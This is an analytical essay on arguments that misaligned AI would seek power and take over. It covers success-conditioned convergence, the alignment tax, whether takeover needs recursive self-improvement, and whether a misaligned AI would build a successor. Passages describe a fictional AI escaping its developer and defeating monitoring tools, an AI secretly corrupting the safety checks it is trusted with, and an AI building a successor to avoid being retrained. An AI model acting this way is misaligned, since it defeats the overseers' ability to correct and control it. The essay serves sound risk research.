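Bensinger's argument would be circular if someone used it to show that powerful AI is dangerous and then defended it by pointing to the powerful AI that the plan would build. He instead argues that hard tasks take dangerous knowledge, that resources help with almost any plan, and that people could interfere. His example of interference is that people might build a rival AI, which assumes that AI is powerful but not that the plan creates one. The Lego game confirms that selecting for success can favour killing people even when no step builds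 an AI and no action has a motive.

But a game can't show how common such plans are for real tasks. To establish that most AI-free plans for building the mirror are deadly, Bensinger would need to show that seizing resources raises a plan's chance of success enough to make up for the added length, and that the deadly plans outweigh those that rely on willing people. He shows neither, and the commenter gives no figures for the opposite view.

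The commenter's doubt that short random plans tell us much about AI in practice doesn't depend on the charge of circularity. The doubt would remain even if nearly all such plans were deadly with or without a step for building an AI, because companies don't get their AI systems' plans by picking short ones at random.

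## Which plans would a trained AI choose?

Companies get plans from AI systems they have trained, so in practice it matters which plans those systems would choose. Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind who speaks only for himself, addressed this question in January 2026 in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He was responding to Bensinger and to Zack M. Davis, who had said in a group discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology.

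Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out what to do next, including its goals, its rules of thumb and the way it searches. One reader worried that the word "psychology" would make people think of humanlike minds, and Turner looked for a replacement but decided to keep it. He denies that anyone can establish that advanced AI is dangerous by looking at the plans alone. He doesn't claim that it is safe, or that it won't tend to pick dangerous plans.

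### Counting goals and counting plans

Turner thinks people have been using one name for two claims. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, while Bensinger claims that most of the plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls the second claim success-conditioned convergence. He wrote his doctorate on instrumental convergence and says it still took him a while to see the difference.

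Both claims need an assumption about how the AI chooses. A goal alone doesn't determine what an AI does. Turner's retargetability theorem, for example, doesn't apply to a machine that switches itself off whatever its goal. Similarly, we can't say what share of successful plans is dangerous without first assigning each plan a probability. Bensinger gives shorter plans more weight and excludes plans that fail. Turner replies that this already assumes something about which plans AIs tend to choose. An AI that hates lying and an AI that hates people could have the same possible plans and choose different ones.

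The world limits what any planner can do. Turner imagines standing in the middle of a long hallway with a few minutes to spend. A one-way door at one end leads to baskets of bananas, and one at the other end leads to crates of apples. He can't eat both, however much he wants to. But the doors don't determine which fruit he eats, or whether he stays in the hallway.

Turner is right as a matter of logic, because any percentage of plans depends on how we weight them. But if nearly every plan that works is dangerous, most reasonable ways of weighting them might give the same answer.

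### What a safe plan costs

Turner describes an AI's way of choosing as a plan-generating function, f, which takes the set of possible plans and returns the one the AI selects. He thinks that people who say the danger lies in the task are quietly assuming one particular function:

f_pure-success(Plans) = the plan p with the highest SuccessProbability(p)

A second function, f_safe-success, picks the safe plan most likely to succeed. The alignment tax is the difference between that plan's chance of success and the chance of the best plan overall. If the best plan for curing a disease has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the best safe plan has a 70 per cent chance, the tax is 20 percentage points.

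With no tax, at least one safe plan is as good as any dangerous one, so an AI that still chooses a dangerous plan does so because of how it chooses. With a total tax, no safe plan could work. Turner's example is the task of torturing everyone forever. The danger there comes from the task itself, whatever the AI's psychology. He notes that neither Bensinger nor Davis thinks tasks like brain emulation are of this kind.

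That leaves a partial tax. Its size is a fact about the world, but AIs may differ in whether they accept it. Turner contrasts Google's Gemini with "MechaHitler", a name that xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself in 2025. An honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that would probably work and keep looking for a safe one, which MechaHitler seems less likely to do.

Even a tiny tax would lead an AI that cares only about success to choose a dangerous plan. It would prefer a dangerous plan with a 90.1 per cent chance of working to a safe one with a 90 per cent chance. Some tax is plausible for almost any hard task, for the reasons Bensinger gives: resources help, and people might interfere. His conclusion is therefore quite plausible for a pure success maximizer, and the dispute is largely about whether companies will build one. Someone might argue that they will because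 such systems are more profitable. Turner replies that this argument is about economic competition and still depends on how AI systems trade safety against success.

One reader pointed out that his "psychology" is broad enough to include an AI with a perfect ban on unsafe actions, which nobody knows how to build. This doesn't affect the definition of the tax, but a small tax is less comforting if no developer can build such an AI.

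### How the share of dangerous plans changes

Suppose an AI thinks up 100,000 plans for a hard task, and 30 per cent of them involve seeking power. If 10 per cent of those plans succeed, but only 0.1 per cent of the rest do, then 3,000 successful plans involve seeking power and 70 don't. So about 98 per cent of the successful plans involve seeking power.

Now suppose training has made power-seeking plans much rarer, so that only 0.01 per cent of the candidates seek power. One of those 10 plans succeeds, and so do about 100 of the others. Only about 1 per cent of the successful plans now seek power, even though seeking power still makes a plan 100 times as likely to succeed. Power-seeking plans make up half of the successes when they are just under 1 per cent of the candidates.

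The commenter on the MIRI essay who doubted that deadly plans would dominate made a similar point in 2023, without the numbers. They suspected that Bensinger was assuming the AI would try to maximize its chance of success, and thought all the danger came from that assumption. If the AI instead took the first plan that seemed good enough, the outcome would depend on how it searched for plans, which only experiments could reveal.

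Suppose that 0.01 per cent of the same candidate plans still involve seeking power, and that the AI can tell how likely each plan is to work. If it always picks the plan most likely to work, it will seek power whenever it considers even one power-seeking plan.

| Plans the AI considers | Chance that it picks one that seeks power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 per cent |
| 100 | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 per cent |
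| 10,000 | 63 per cent |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99 per cent |

An AI that accepts the first plan with at least a 0.05 per cent chance of working would take its first candidate, and would seek power one time in 10,000. But if it requires a 5 per cent chance, it will reject every peaceful plan and keep searching until it finds one that seeks power. A user who wants a very hard task done will probably set a high threshold. The commenter's "good enough" AI is therefore safe only if peaceful plans can meet the threshold, or if the AI will report that it has found no acceptable plan.

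Turner thinks someone could reasonably conjecture that training an AI hard for success might by default produce a psychology that selects dangerous plans, largely because so many of the available plans are unsafe. He doesn't argue for or against this conjecture. Judging by the table, it could be true even if unsafe plans were rare, provided that the AI searched widely and cared only about success.

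### Gas in two containers

One reply to Turner's essay compares AI plans to a gas in two equal containers joined by an open sliding door. Someone closes the door, hoping to trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, and fails. The obvious explanation is that hardly any arrangements of the particles are so uneven. In principle, the person could have fitted a device that tracks the particles and moves the door very fast to let them through in only one direction, but that possibility doesn't make the explanation a bad one.

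The commenter thought AI might be similar. Perhaps most programs that lead to a mind-uploading device also kill everyone, and perhaps that is a good rough explanation of why a particular AI would, even though a differently designed AI might not. The commenter had no firm view on whether this was true, but objected that Turner had shown only that a safer distribution of plans is possible, which is a weak answer to someone who claims that nearly all successful programs are lethal.

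Turner partly disagreed. He said that how much psychology matters depends on the task and its alignment tax, and that it is still false that the problem lies in the programs themselves rather than in how we choose among them. The commenter agreed that the way of choosing was at fault, but thought people could reasonably blame the programs as shorthand, just as they blame the arrangements of the gas.

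The gas explanation works partly because the probabilities are so extreme, and nobody has comparable figures for plans. If there were only 100 particles, more than 55 per cent of them would be in the left-hand container about 14 per cent of the time. With 1,000 particles this would happen about once in 1,400 tries, and with 10,000 less than once in 10^23. A cubic centimetre of air contains more than 10^19 molecules.

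It also works because the person at the door has no idea where the particles are. Developers do have some idea of what their AI systems are doing, and they penalize harmful answers when they see them, so training is a crude version of the tracking device. It can miss harm that developers don't notice, and they may notice less as plans become harder to understand.

Researchers could test whether AI plans behave like the gas by giving the same difficult tasks to AI systems with very different training and measuring what share of the plans that would work are dangerous. If the comparison is good, the share should be high for all the systems and rise as the tasks get harder, whatever their developers did to prevent it. If it is bad, a change in training should greatly reduce the share without making the systems much less successful. Researchers can safely run such tests only on tasks much easier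 than the ones that worry Bensinger, so they would learn more from how the share changes with difficulty than from the result on any one task.

### Learning from human data

Although Bensinger acknowledges in the MIRI essay that companies don't draw plans at random, he argues that current machine learning is heading towards systems whose plans resemble random ones more than those of a civilization of people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann. He concedes that neither comparison is a good description, but he expects AI plans to be neither weak nor human.

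The researcher Quintin Pope objected that one can describe any training process as a random draw from something. The description has no consequences until someone says which solutions the draw favours among those that fit the data equally well, and how this preference, called an inductive bias, differs from that of human learning. Pope saw no reason why a preference for short texts in a formal language should describe neural network training, or describe it better than it describes how people learn.

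Another commenter cited evidence that makes the random draw sound less strange. According to the commenter, ordinary training has nearly the same bias as giving a network random settings over and over until it happens to do well on its training data. But that procedure draws from the networks that do well in training, not from the plans that would emulate a brain. A network trained on human writing does well by predicting what people write.

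One of Bensinger's defenders asked why it isn't enough for Bensinger's argument that the biases of networks and people differ at all, since an arbitrary bias is unlikely to produce the plans that people would make. Pope answered that people also differ from one another without all being dangerously misaligned. He gave the example of patients who had the main connection between the halves of their brains cut, which is a large change in architecture but didn't give them alien values. He added that training on human data gives networks at least some humanlike biases.

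Another defender accepted the point about human data but thought that networks would still differ from people far more than any two people differ from each other, and put the burden of proof on anyone who expects things to go well. Pope thought the evidence slightly or moderately favoured similar biases in brains and networks, and that the implications for alignment were unclear. The disagreement was fairly modest, given how strongly he had worded his first objection.

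Jacob Cannell went much further. He said that language models learn the same internal representations as the language areas of the human brain, and pick up human biases and limitations. He thought this was to be expected from training a network on the output of human brains, and called language models "extremely human, not alien at all". A critic answered that the same argument would also apply to an ideal predictor of the Solomonoff kind, which could learn from the same text with the same aim of predicting what comes next, but wouldn't think like a person. Cannell replied that such a predictor would recreate actual human brains inside its model of the world. The critic accepted that it might, but saw no reason why the simulated people would make the system's plans.

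Another critic imagined intelligent alien children raised in an orphanage on Earth, where they had to watch television and read the internet. The critic expected a language model to be even more alien than these children. Cannell thought the children would grow up with a mostly human outlook, and he wasn't sure that a language model would be any stranger.

Cannell was hopeful because human writing contains plans and value judgements as well as facts, so he thought developers could influence a model's goals by choosing its training text. He never claimed that humanlike systems would be safe by default, since people aren't reliably safe either. He also agreed that two AI systems with exactly the same understanding of the world could still try to kill each other if their rewards differed.

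If a model learned to plan from human writing, most of its plans for curing a disease should look like medical research, and very few should look like a coup. But if a company then trains the model on whether its plans work, it rewards any plan that works. One reader of Turner's essay observed that the facts about the world that make so many successful plans dangerous also influence which planners training produces. The more of this training a model gets, the less we can infer about its plans from the writing it learned from.

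### How human must safe motives be?

In an essay criticizing the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith asks how much any remaining strangeness would matter. (He was about to join Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and said he was speaking for himself.) In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of alien drives that prove catastrophic in powerful systems. Carlsmith thinks AI systems' motives will quite likely be alien in important ways, but he doubts that this makes disaster nearly certain.

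Carlsmith begins with a difference between AI training and evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare. Evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently people had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early on, so later training can use those concepts. Carlsmith says that understanding a concept isn't the same as caring about it, but he thinks it makes caring more likely. He also complains that pessimists count each case of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

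Carlsmith's main argument is that we need AI systems that are motivated to follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. This refusal concerns what the AI does, whatever it would like the distant future to contain. Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI that people could safely leave to reshape the whole future without accepting correction. Carlsmith grants that a slight error in such an AI's goals could be disastrous, because it would pursue them so hard. But he doesn't want anyone to build a sovereign, because even a perfectly benevolent one would take over the world.

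Such an AI could refuse for quite strange reasons. Image classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses, even though pictures carefully altered to fool them can cause mistakes no person would make. Carlsmith thinks an AI's refusals could be similar. They would need to work in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets, but not in every situation anyone could invent.

I think this is the best answer to the claim that values must be exactly right, but it makes safety depend heavily on the AI's refusals. An AI that also has long-term goals might still find a route to power that its refusals don't cover, or fake good motives during training. Carlsmith still has both worries, and adds that alien motives would make it harder to predict when a refusal will fail. Developers might also have to get this right the first time a failure could be catastrophic. He calls it extremely dangerous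 to rely on the refusals of alien systems that are smarter than people, and if developers have to do so, he wants them to move quickly to something better.

### Would an AI that avoids power be too weak?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticized the case for inevitable takeover in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes the argument as a prediction about training. Developers train an AI to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs, and gaining power helps with all of these. The AI would generalize from this, coming either to want power for its own sake or to reason about each new task in a way that leads it to seek power. It would then treat the real world as another task and seek power there too.

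Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often tidy stories about these systems turn out to be wrong. He rejects the assumption that an AI must pursue one narrow goal and work out for itself every way to achieve it. Models first learn a wide range of humanlike personas from human writing, and later training seems mostly to select among these. That training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that power would help.

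Amodei still considers misalignment a real risk. He thinks a model might rebel because it was trained on so many stories in which AIs rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves extinction for how it treats animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. It might even have a power-hungry personality and enjoy being a villain more than anything it could achieve that way. But he denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable or even probable.

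These examples weaken the case for convergence, but they don't make takeover much less frightening. They also make its likelihood harder to estimate, because there is no obvious way to add up the chances of many strange failures. Amodei concedes something similar in a footnote, where he says that the further hidden assumptions should make us worry less about the standard story and more about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

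One critic replied that Amodei had missed the point. The critic argued that power-seeking helps to explain economics, biology, computer security and many conflicts between people, so the behaviour of current models can't refute the idea. An AI that doesn't show any form of convergent behaviour, on this view, won't be powerful enough to do what people want from it. And even if someone built a safe system that was powerful enough, somebody else could build a stronger one that sought power, probably with much less effort.

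A defender of Amodei gave the example of a programming agent that might see that taking over the world would slightly raise its chances of finishing the software, and still write the code, because training has given it the habits of a good programmer and no wish to maximize the probability that the software exists. People are often like this, and can agree that an argument for seizing power is logically sound, feel nothing, and go back to work. The defender admitted that habits aren't enough for everything, since nobody could have reached the Moon without reasoning carefully about consequences. The critic thought examples of unambitious people were irrelevant, and said that to see how powerful reasoning about consequences is, we should look at cut-throat competition, where the winners can win by a lot.

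The first half of the critic's reply in effect claims that, for the most important tasks, aligning an AI would remove all or nearly all of its ability to do them (a total or near-total "alignment tax"). Programming is a counterexample among easier tasks, and the critic gives no evidence about harder ones. An AI can also reason carefully about rockets without applying the same reasoning to the people who might switch it off.

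The second half of the argument holds even if making an AI safe leaves it only slightly less capable. A developer who skips the safety work can then build a somewhat stronger system, and a safe AI elsewhere doesn't make that system safe. This is a claim about what companies will do, and Amodei's own essay supports it. He expects commercial competition to make it increasingly hard for them to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and he thinks only legislation can solve the problem.

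## Does a takeover require AI that improves AI?

The fifth premise of the takeover argument is that misaligned AI systems could succeed if they tried to take control. This depends on how capable the systems become and how well people can resist them, so claims about the systems' goals or plans can't establish it. The usual explanation of how AI could become capable enough is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI does AI research. If a takeover is plausible only with this loop, anyone who doubts the loop can reject the argument, and a ban on automated AI research would remove most of the danger.

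### An intelligence explosion and a decisive lead

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good had no doubt that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that he was assuming the process can repeat, with the first AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on.

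Bostrom connected an intelligence explosion with takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, the leader can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI on the same hardware. If efficiency doubles every month, it can run 64 times as many.

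Other AI systems would pose little threat to an AI with a lead like that, and people might have had very little time to test it. So the loop seems to support several premises, and critics argue that these premises are much weaker without it. One such critic, the writer Clara Collier, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible* (2025). She calls the intelligence explosion probably the most controversial premise among people who, like her, seriously worry about superintelligent AI. She says most researchers in the field expect future systems to stay similar enough to current ones for today's safety work to be useful.

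### Takeover by AIs no smarter than people

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a takeover doesn't require superintelligence. He thought AI systems with roughly human skills would threaten civilization as a whole if they wanted to disempower people and were about as numerous as we are.

A company could run a great many copies of an AI, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy. According to Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a company with enough hardware to train a leading system could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies on that hardware. This number grows as systems get larger. Under the usual rule for training language models, a company that uses 100 times as much computing power for training should make the model only ten times as large. Each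 copy then takes about ten times as much computing power to run, so the training hardware can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

Suppose a company can run ten million copies of an AI, still far fewer than the world's eight billion people. If the efficiency of its software doubles every six months, which Eth and Davidson estimate is roughly the current rate, the same hardware could run eight billion copies of an equally capable AI in just under five years. New data centres would shorten the wait. Human engineers could make all of these improvements themselves, so the number of AIs could match the number of people without any AI doing research.

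The number of copies can overstate how much work they would do, though. Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI systems to match human researchers might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the count also leaves out some advantages of AI workers. They can work day and night, and one of them can draw up a plan and then copy itself, so that the whole team already understands it.

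Karnofsky's argument makes it hard to argue that a takeover needs an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that people would let a population of misaligned AIs grow large enough to take over. Companies would have to build the data centres and put the copies to work, probably over several years, and some of the copies would presumably do something alarming meanwhile. The copies would also need to act together, which is easier to imagine for copies of one model, which share its faults, than for systems from rival companies.

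Slower feedback loops outside AI research could also make a takeover easier. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes loops that could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times without superintelligence, although they might take five to 20 years instead of a few months. If AI systems were running companies and controlling military hardware by then, a takeover would require a smaller jump in ability.

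### Does the 2025 book depend on an explosion?

Yudkowsky once treated recursive self-improvement as central. In 1998 he coined the term "seed AI" for a system that would start it. But in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he said he would now ask more generally how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimization. Recursive self-improvement had become only one part of that question.

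He and Soares go further in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is fairly likely that an AI will rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence, but say their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. In their view, the possibility of very fast progress makes action more urgent but doesn't change the outcome.

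Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to expect sudden changes even if AI does no research. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times as large, yet only humans have been to the moon. Small improvements may have crossed some threshold that nobody has identified. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average and grows if each produces slightly more. After 1,000 rounds at 0.99 new neutrons each, 23,000 neutrons would shrink to about one, while at 1.01 a single neutron would become about 21,000.

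Collier thinks the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They say that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence, which is why they expect failure. She thinks this claim assumes that current systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. As long as progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one chance.

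A MIRI researcher answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). In the book, a fictional AI called Sable escapes from its developer's control and takes over the world, but it can't improve itself much until after the takeover. According to the researcher, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument didn't need an intelligence explosion.

In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to describe the missing premise as an intelligence explosion, but she still thought the story relied on a radical break from earlier systems. Sable's developers let it think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to get around its training and escape. Another commenter replied that earlier AI systems in the story had similar thoughts, and that Sable was the first one clever enough to act on them. A further commenter agreed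 with Collier on one detail. During the night, Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the company's monitoring tools, which a more gradual story might not have included.

According to Collier, Sable also realizes that it can gain new skills by updating its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. So the story includes some AI improving AI, but one system adjusting itself is much less than a loop in which each generation of AI does the research to build the next.

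### Would gradual progress give people more chances?

The MIRI researcher compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers may have learned a great deal from earlier space missions, but they get only one chance to deflect it. Similarly, working with weaker AI systems may teach people useful things, but it doesn't give them experience with one strong enough to take over the world.

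Collier replied that no particular level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over, because success also depends on what the AI's opponents can do, and they may have powerful AI systems of their own. She thought there could be a wide range of capability levels at which AI systems outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity on their own. For example, biologists told her that the bioengineering in typical takeover stories would require many rounds of slow laboratory experiments.

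She is probably right that gradual progress would give people more time to learn, but they might learn less than they hope. The MIRI researcher points out that an AI too weak to take over has no reason to think about doing so, so the first dangerous AI might also be the first to scheme seriously. An attempt is worthwhile for the AI only when its chance of success is high enough, so even if its abilities improve gradually, a small gain could make it abruptly stop cooperating.

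Collier agrees that there is an unacceptably high chance that superintelligence would kill us all, but her main objection is that the book doesn't show this to be inevitable. The MIRI researcher is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and claims only that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if progress is fairly slow. So both think AI could be extremely dangerous without an intelligence explosion, and they differ mainly over how much gradual progress would help.

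### Which premises does a faster loop affect?

Even if a takeover doesn't require the loop, the loop could make one more likely. It would most directly affect the fifth premise, because it could widen the gap between the most capable AI and everyone who might stop it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists this among the dangers, since a rival a few months behind would fall further behind in capability. But the loop needn't produce a single winner. The MIRI researcher sees no reason why several AI systems couldn't improve quickly at about the same time. They might then keep one another in check, but people without such systems would fall behind all of them.

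A faster loop would also leave less time to notice and correct mistakes. This affects the second premise, that some systems will be misaligned, and again the fifth, because people can stop an attempt only if they detect it in time. Suppose a company spends three months testing each AI before releasing it. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the company's newest software will be about 1.4 times as efficient as the tested version when the test ends. If efficiency doubles every month, the newest software will be eight times as efficient, and people may learn little about it from the test. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that if each release is a much bigger step, society may have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

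The second premise also depends on who does the safety work. If AI systems do years of research in a few months, people won't be able to check it all, and companies will have to leave much of the checking to AI. If those systems are trustworthy, safety research might speed up along with other research, but a single misaligned AI doing this checking could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it.

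The loop has little direct bearing on the third and fourth premises. Who wrote the training code doesn't determine whether a misaligned goal gives an AI reason to seek power, or whether that includes power over people. Good's intelligence explosion would make an AI's takeover attempt more likely to succeed, but the AI would still need a reason to make the attempt.

### When does each improvement come sooner than the last?

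How much the loop matters depends on how fast it runs. AI systems that do AI research speed up progress, but research gets harder as people and machines use up the easy ideas. Eth and Davidson compare these two effects for software alone, with the amount of hardware fixed. They use "software" to mean everything about an AI except the hardware, including its training methods, data and the tools built around it.

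The simplest version of the model needs one number, r. This is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that twice the efficiency means twice as many researchers on the same hardware. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but there are twice as many researchers to do the work. Compared with the previous doubling, it therefore takes

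2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each one needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

Eth and Davidson guess that once AI systems can do all AI research, efficiency might double every month or two. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two months.

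| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to reach 32 times the efficiency | Time to reach 1,024 times the efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 5.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 8 months | 13 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 15 months | About 4 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | About 5 years | About 170 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but over the period that matters here, crossing 1 makes no sudden difference. With an r of 0.8, the software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in four years, compared with five years at the current rate of one doubling every six months. A nuclear chain reaction has a sharp threshold because it goes through so many rounds. After only ten rounds, the number of neutrons would be 90 per cent of the original if each round multiplied it by 0.99, and 110 per cent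 if each round multiplied it by 1.01. So proving that r is slightly below 1 would rule out progress that keeps accelerating, but not a few years of very fast progress.

### Is r above 1?

One can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every six months while the total research done doubled every year, r would be 2. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1.

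Eth and Davidson draw their figures for software from several kinds of AI. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. The cost of running equally good language models has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of six months for both training and running. They note that this estimate leaves out new abilities, which they consider more important than efficiency.

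However, in a study of algorithms of all kinds, not just those used in AI, nearly half of the families had barely improved in several decades at solving very large problems. AI researchers also got much more computing power for experiments as their numbers grew, so some of the progress that the estimate credits to researchers may be due to computing power. If computing power stopped growing, adding researchers might achieve less than it did in the past. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models the loop in more detail, including how far software is from its limits. But both papers rely heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the second is not independent evidence for the first.

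Eth and Davidson think researchers could work around a shortage of computing power, because more efficient software lets experiments run on less of it. They also point out that hardware probably won't stay fixed in practice. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the software feedback loop as one of several that AI development could produce. AI systems that designed better chips would create another.

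### Training takes time

With an r of 2, the simple model fits an infinite number of doublings into less than seven months, which is impossible. The model leaves out the time developers need to design and train a new AI before it can help build the next one, and training can take months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time. In its example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each increase has to travel back to the microphone before it can cause the next. The paper proves that capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, which limits that year's growth.

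This rules out the most extreme kind of explosion, which hardly anyone expected, but growth could still be faster than exponential. If a new generation of the software appeared each month, and the first three were 2, 4 and 16 times as efficient as the ones before them, the software would be 128 times as efficient after three months as it was at the start. This might be worse than smooth progress for people trying to catch mistakes, because most of the increase would come in a single step.

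The same paper points out that models of this type describe efficiency, not intelligence. Software that is 128 times as efficient can run 128 times as many researchers of the same ability. AI systems could also do research to make their successors more intelligent, so the paper treats the efficiency model as something like a lower bound. But there is no agreed way to measure intelligence, so it is unclear what doubling it would mean.

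### Automated AI research in 2026

AI companies already use AI to write code for new systems and run experiments. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode (2026), Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, debated what will happen next with the host, Dwarkesh Patel. Greenblatt said that current systems can match mediocre machine learning researchers, but that such researchers aren't very useful. He expects AI to do all AI research by about 2030 or 2031. His median forecast is that four or five years' worth of progress at the recent rate would then take one year.

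Because hardware couldn't grow that quickly, better methods would have to make up the difference. Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over 1,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thinks a company using today's methods and GPT-3's computing power could train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, the best model of about three years ago. He concludes that achieving five years of overall progress on fixed hardware would take about eight years' worth of improvements in methods.

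He thinks AI research suits current training techniques because a system can measure its own results. Someone trying to train a model in half the time can see when they are halfway there, while someone trying to prove a theorem often can't tell whether they are close. He expects AI systems to have the most trouble with decisions about very large experiments, which a company can afford to run only a few times.

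Patel has long been sceptical of such a rapid speed-up. He thinks much recent progress depends on examples and training tasks from human experts, which AI systems couldn't replace. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil makes up only about 1.5 per cent of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. This is a good answer, since low spending on something doesn't show that it's unimportant. Greenblatt's stronger argument was that training tasks have improved mainly because developers now know which ones to build and use AI to build them. Patel and a student are running an experiment that could help settle this. They are training some models on the newest data with the best methods from each year since 2019, and others on each year's data with the newest methods.

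They also disagreed about whether skill at AI research would carry over to other kinds of work. Patel doubted that a brilliant graduate with no experience could take charge of negotiations with Iran. Greenblatt thought that someone who learns quickly could do quite well with some time to prepare, and that AI systems will become very good at learning on the job. He said that today's systems can learn as much about a large body of code in an hour as a person might in a few weeks, but can't match someone who has worked on it for two years.

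This second disagreement may matter more for a takeover than the speed of the loop. An AI might need to persuade officials, run factories or win a conflict, and none of the estimates of r measures those skills. After the debate, Patel said Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that the speed-up was plausible. But he still wasn't sure how well training on tasks with measurable results would prepare an AI to persuade a president or run a company.

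## Would a misaligned AI want to build its successor?

Two items on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, cognitive enhancement and goal preservation, can conflict. A more capable successor helps an AI reach its goal only if the successor shares that goal. Otherwise the AI has built a stronger rival. A misaligned AI considering a successor therefore faces the problem its developers failed to solve, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its builder intends.

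Yudkowsky and Soares expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement to their book, they say that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because almost any agent can get more of what it wants by becoming smarter.

### How sure would the AI have to be?

Suppose an AI has a 0.2 chance of reaching its goal alone, a 0.9 chance with a successor that shares the goal, and no chance with a successor that doesn't. If q is the chance that the successor will share the goal, building it gives the AI a 0.9 × q chance of success. This is better than 0.2 only if q is greater than 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

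So the AI doesn't need to have solved alignment. Even if it expected to fail to align its successor three times out of four, it would do slightly better by building it. But the better the AI's chance of succeeding alone, the surer it needs to be that the successor would share its goal. If its chance alone were 0.6, it would need to be 67 per cent sure. If its developers were about to discover its goal and retrain it, so that its chance alone was only 0.02, just over 2 per cent would be enough.

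The risk also grows with each generation. Suppose it takes ten successors in a row to reach the 0.9 chance of success, and each step preserves the goal with a probability of 0.9. The goal then survives all ten steps about 35 per cent of the time, which is still high enough to justify building them. If the probability at each step is 0.85, the figure falls to about 20 per cent, and the AI should stay as it is. It could also study alignment before building a successor, provided nobody was about to replace it.

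### Salib's argument

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He starts from the standard case for fearing AI: alignment is hard, a capable system can have almost any goal, and gaining power helps achieve most goals. None of these premises depends on who builds the system, so if people have reason to fear a more capable AI, a less capable AI does too.

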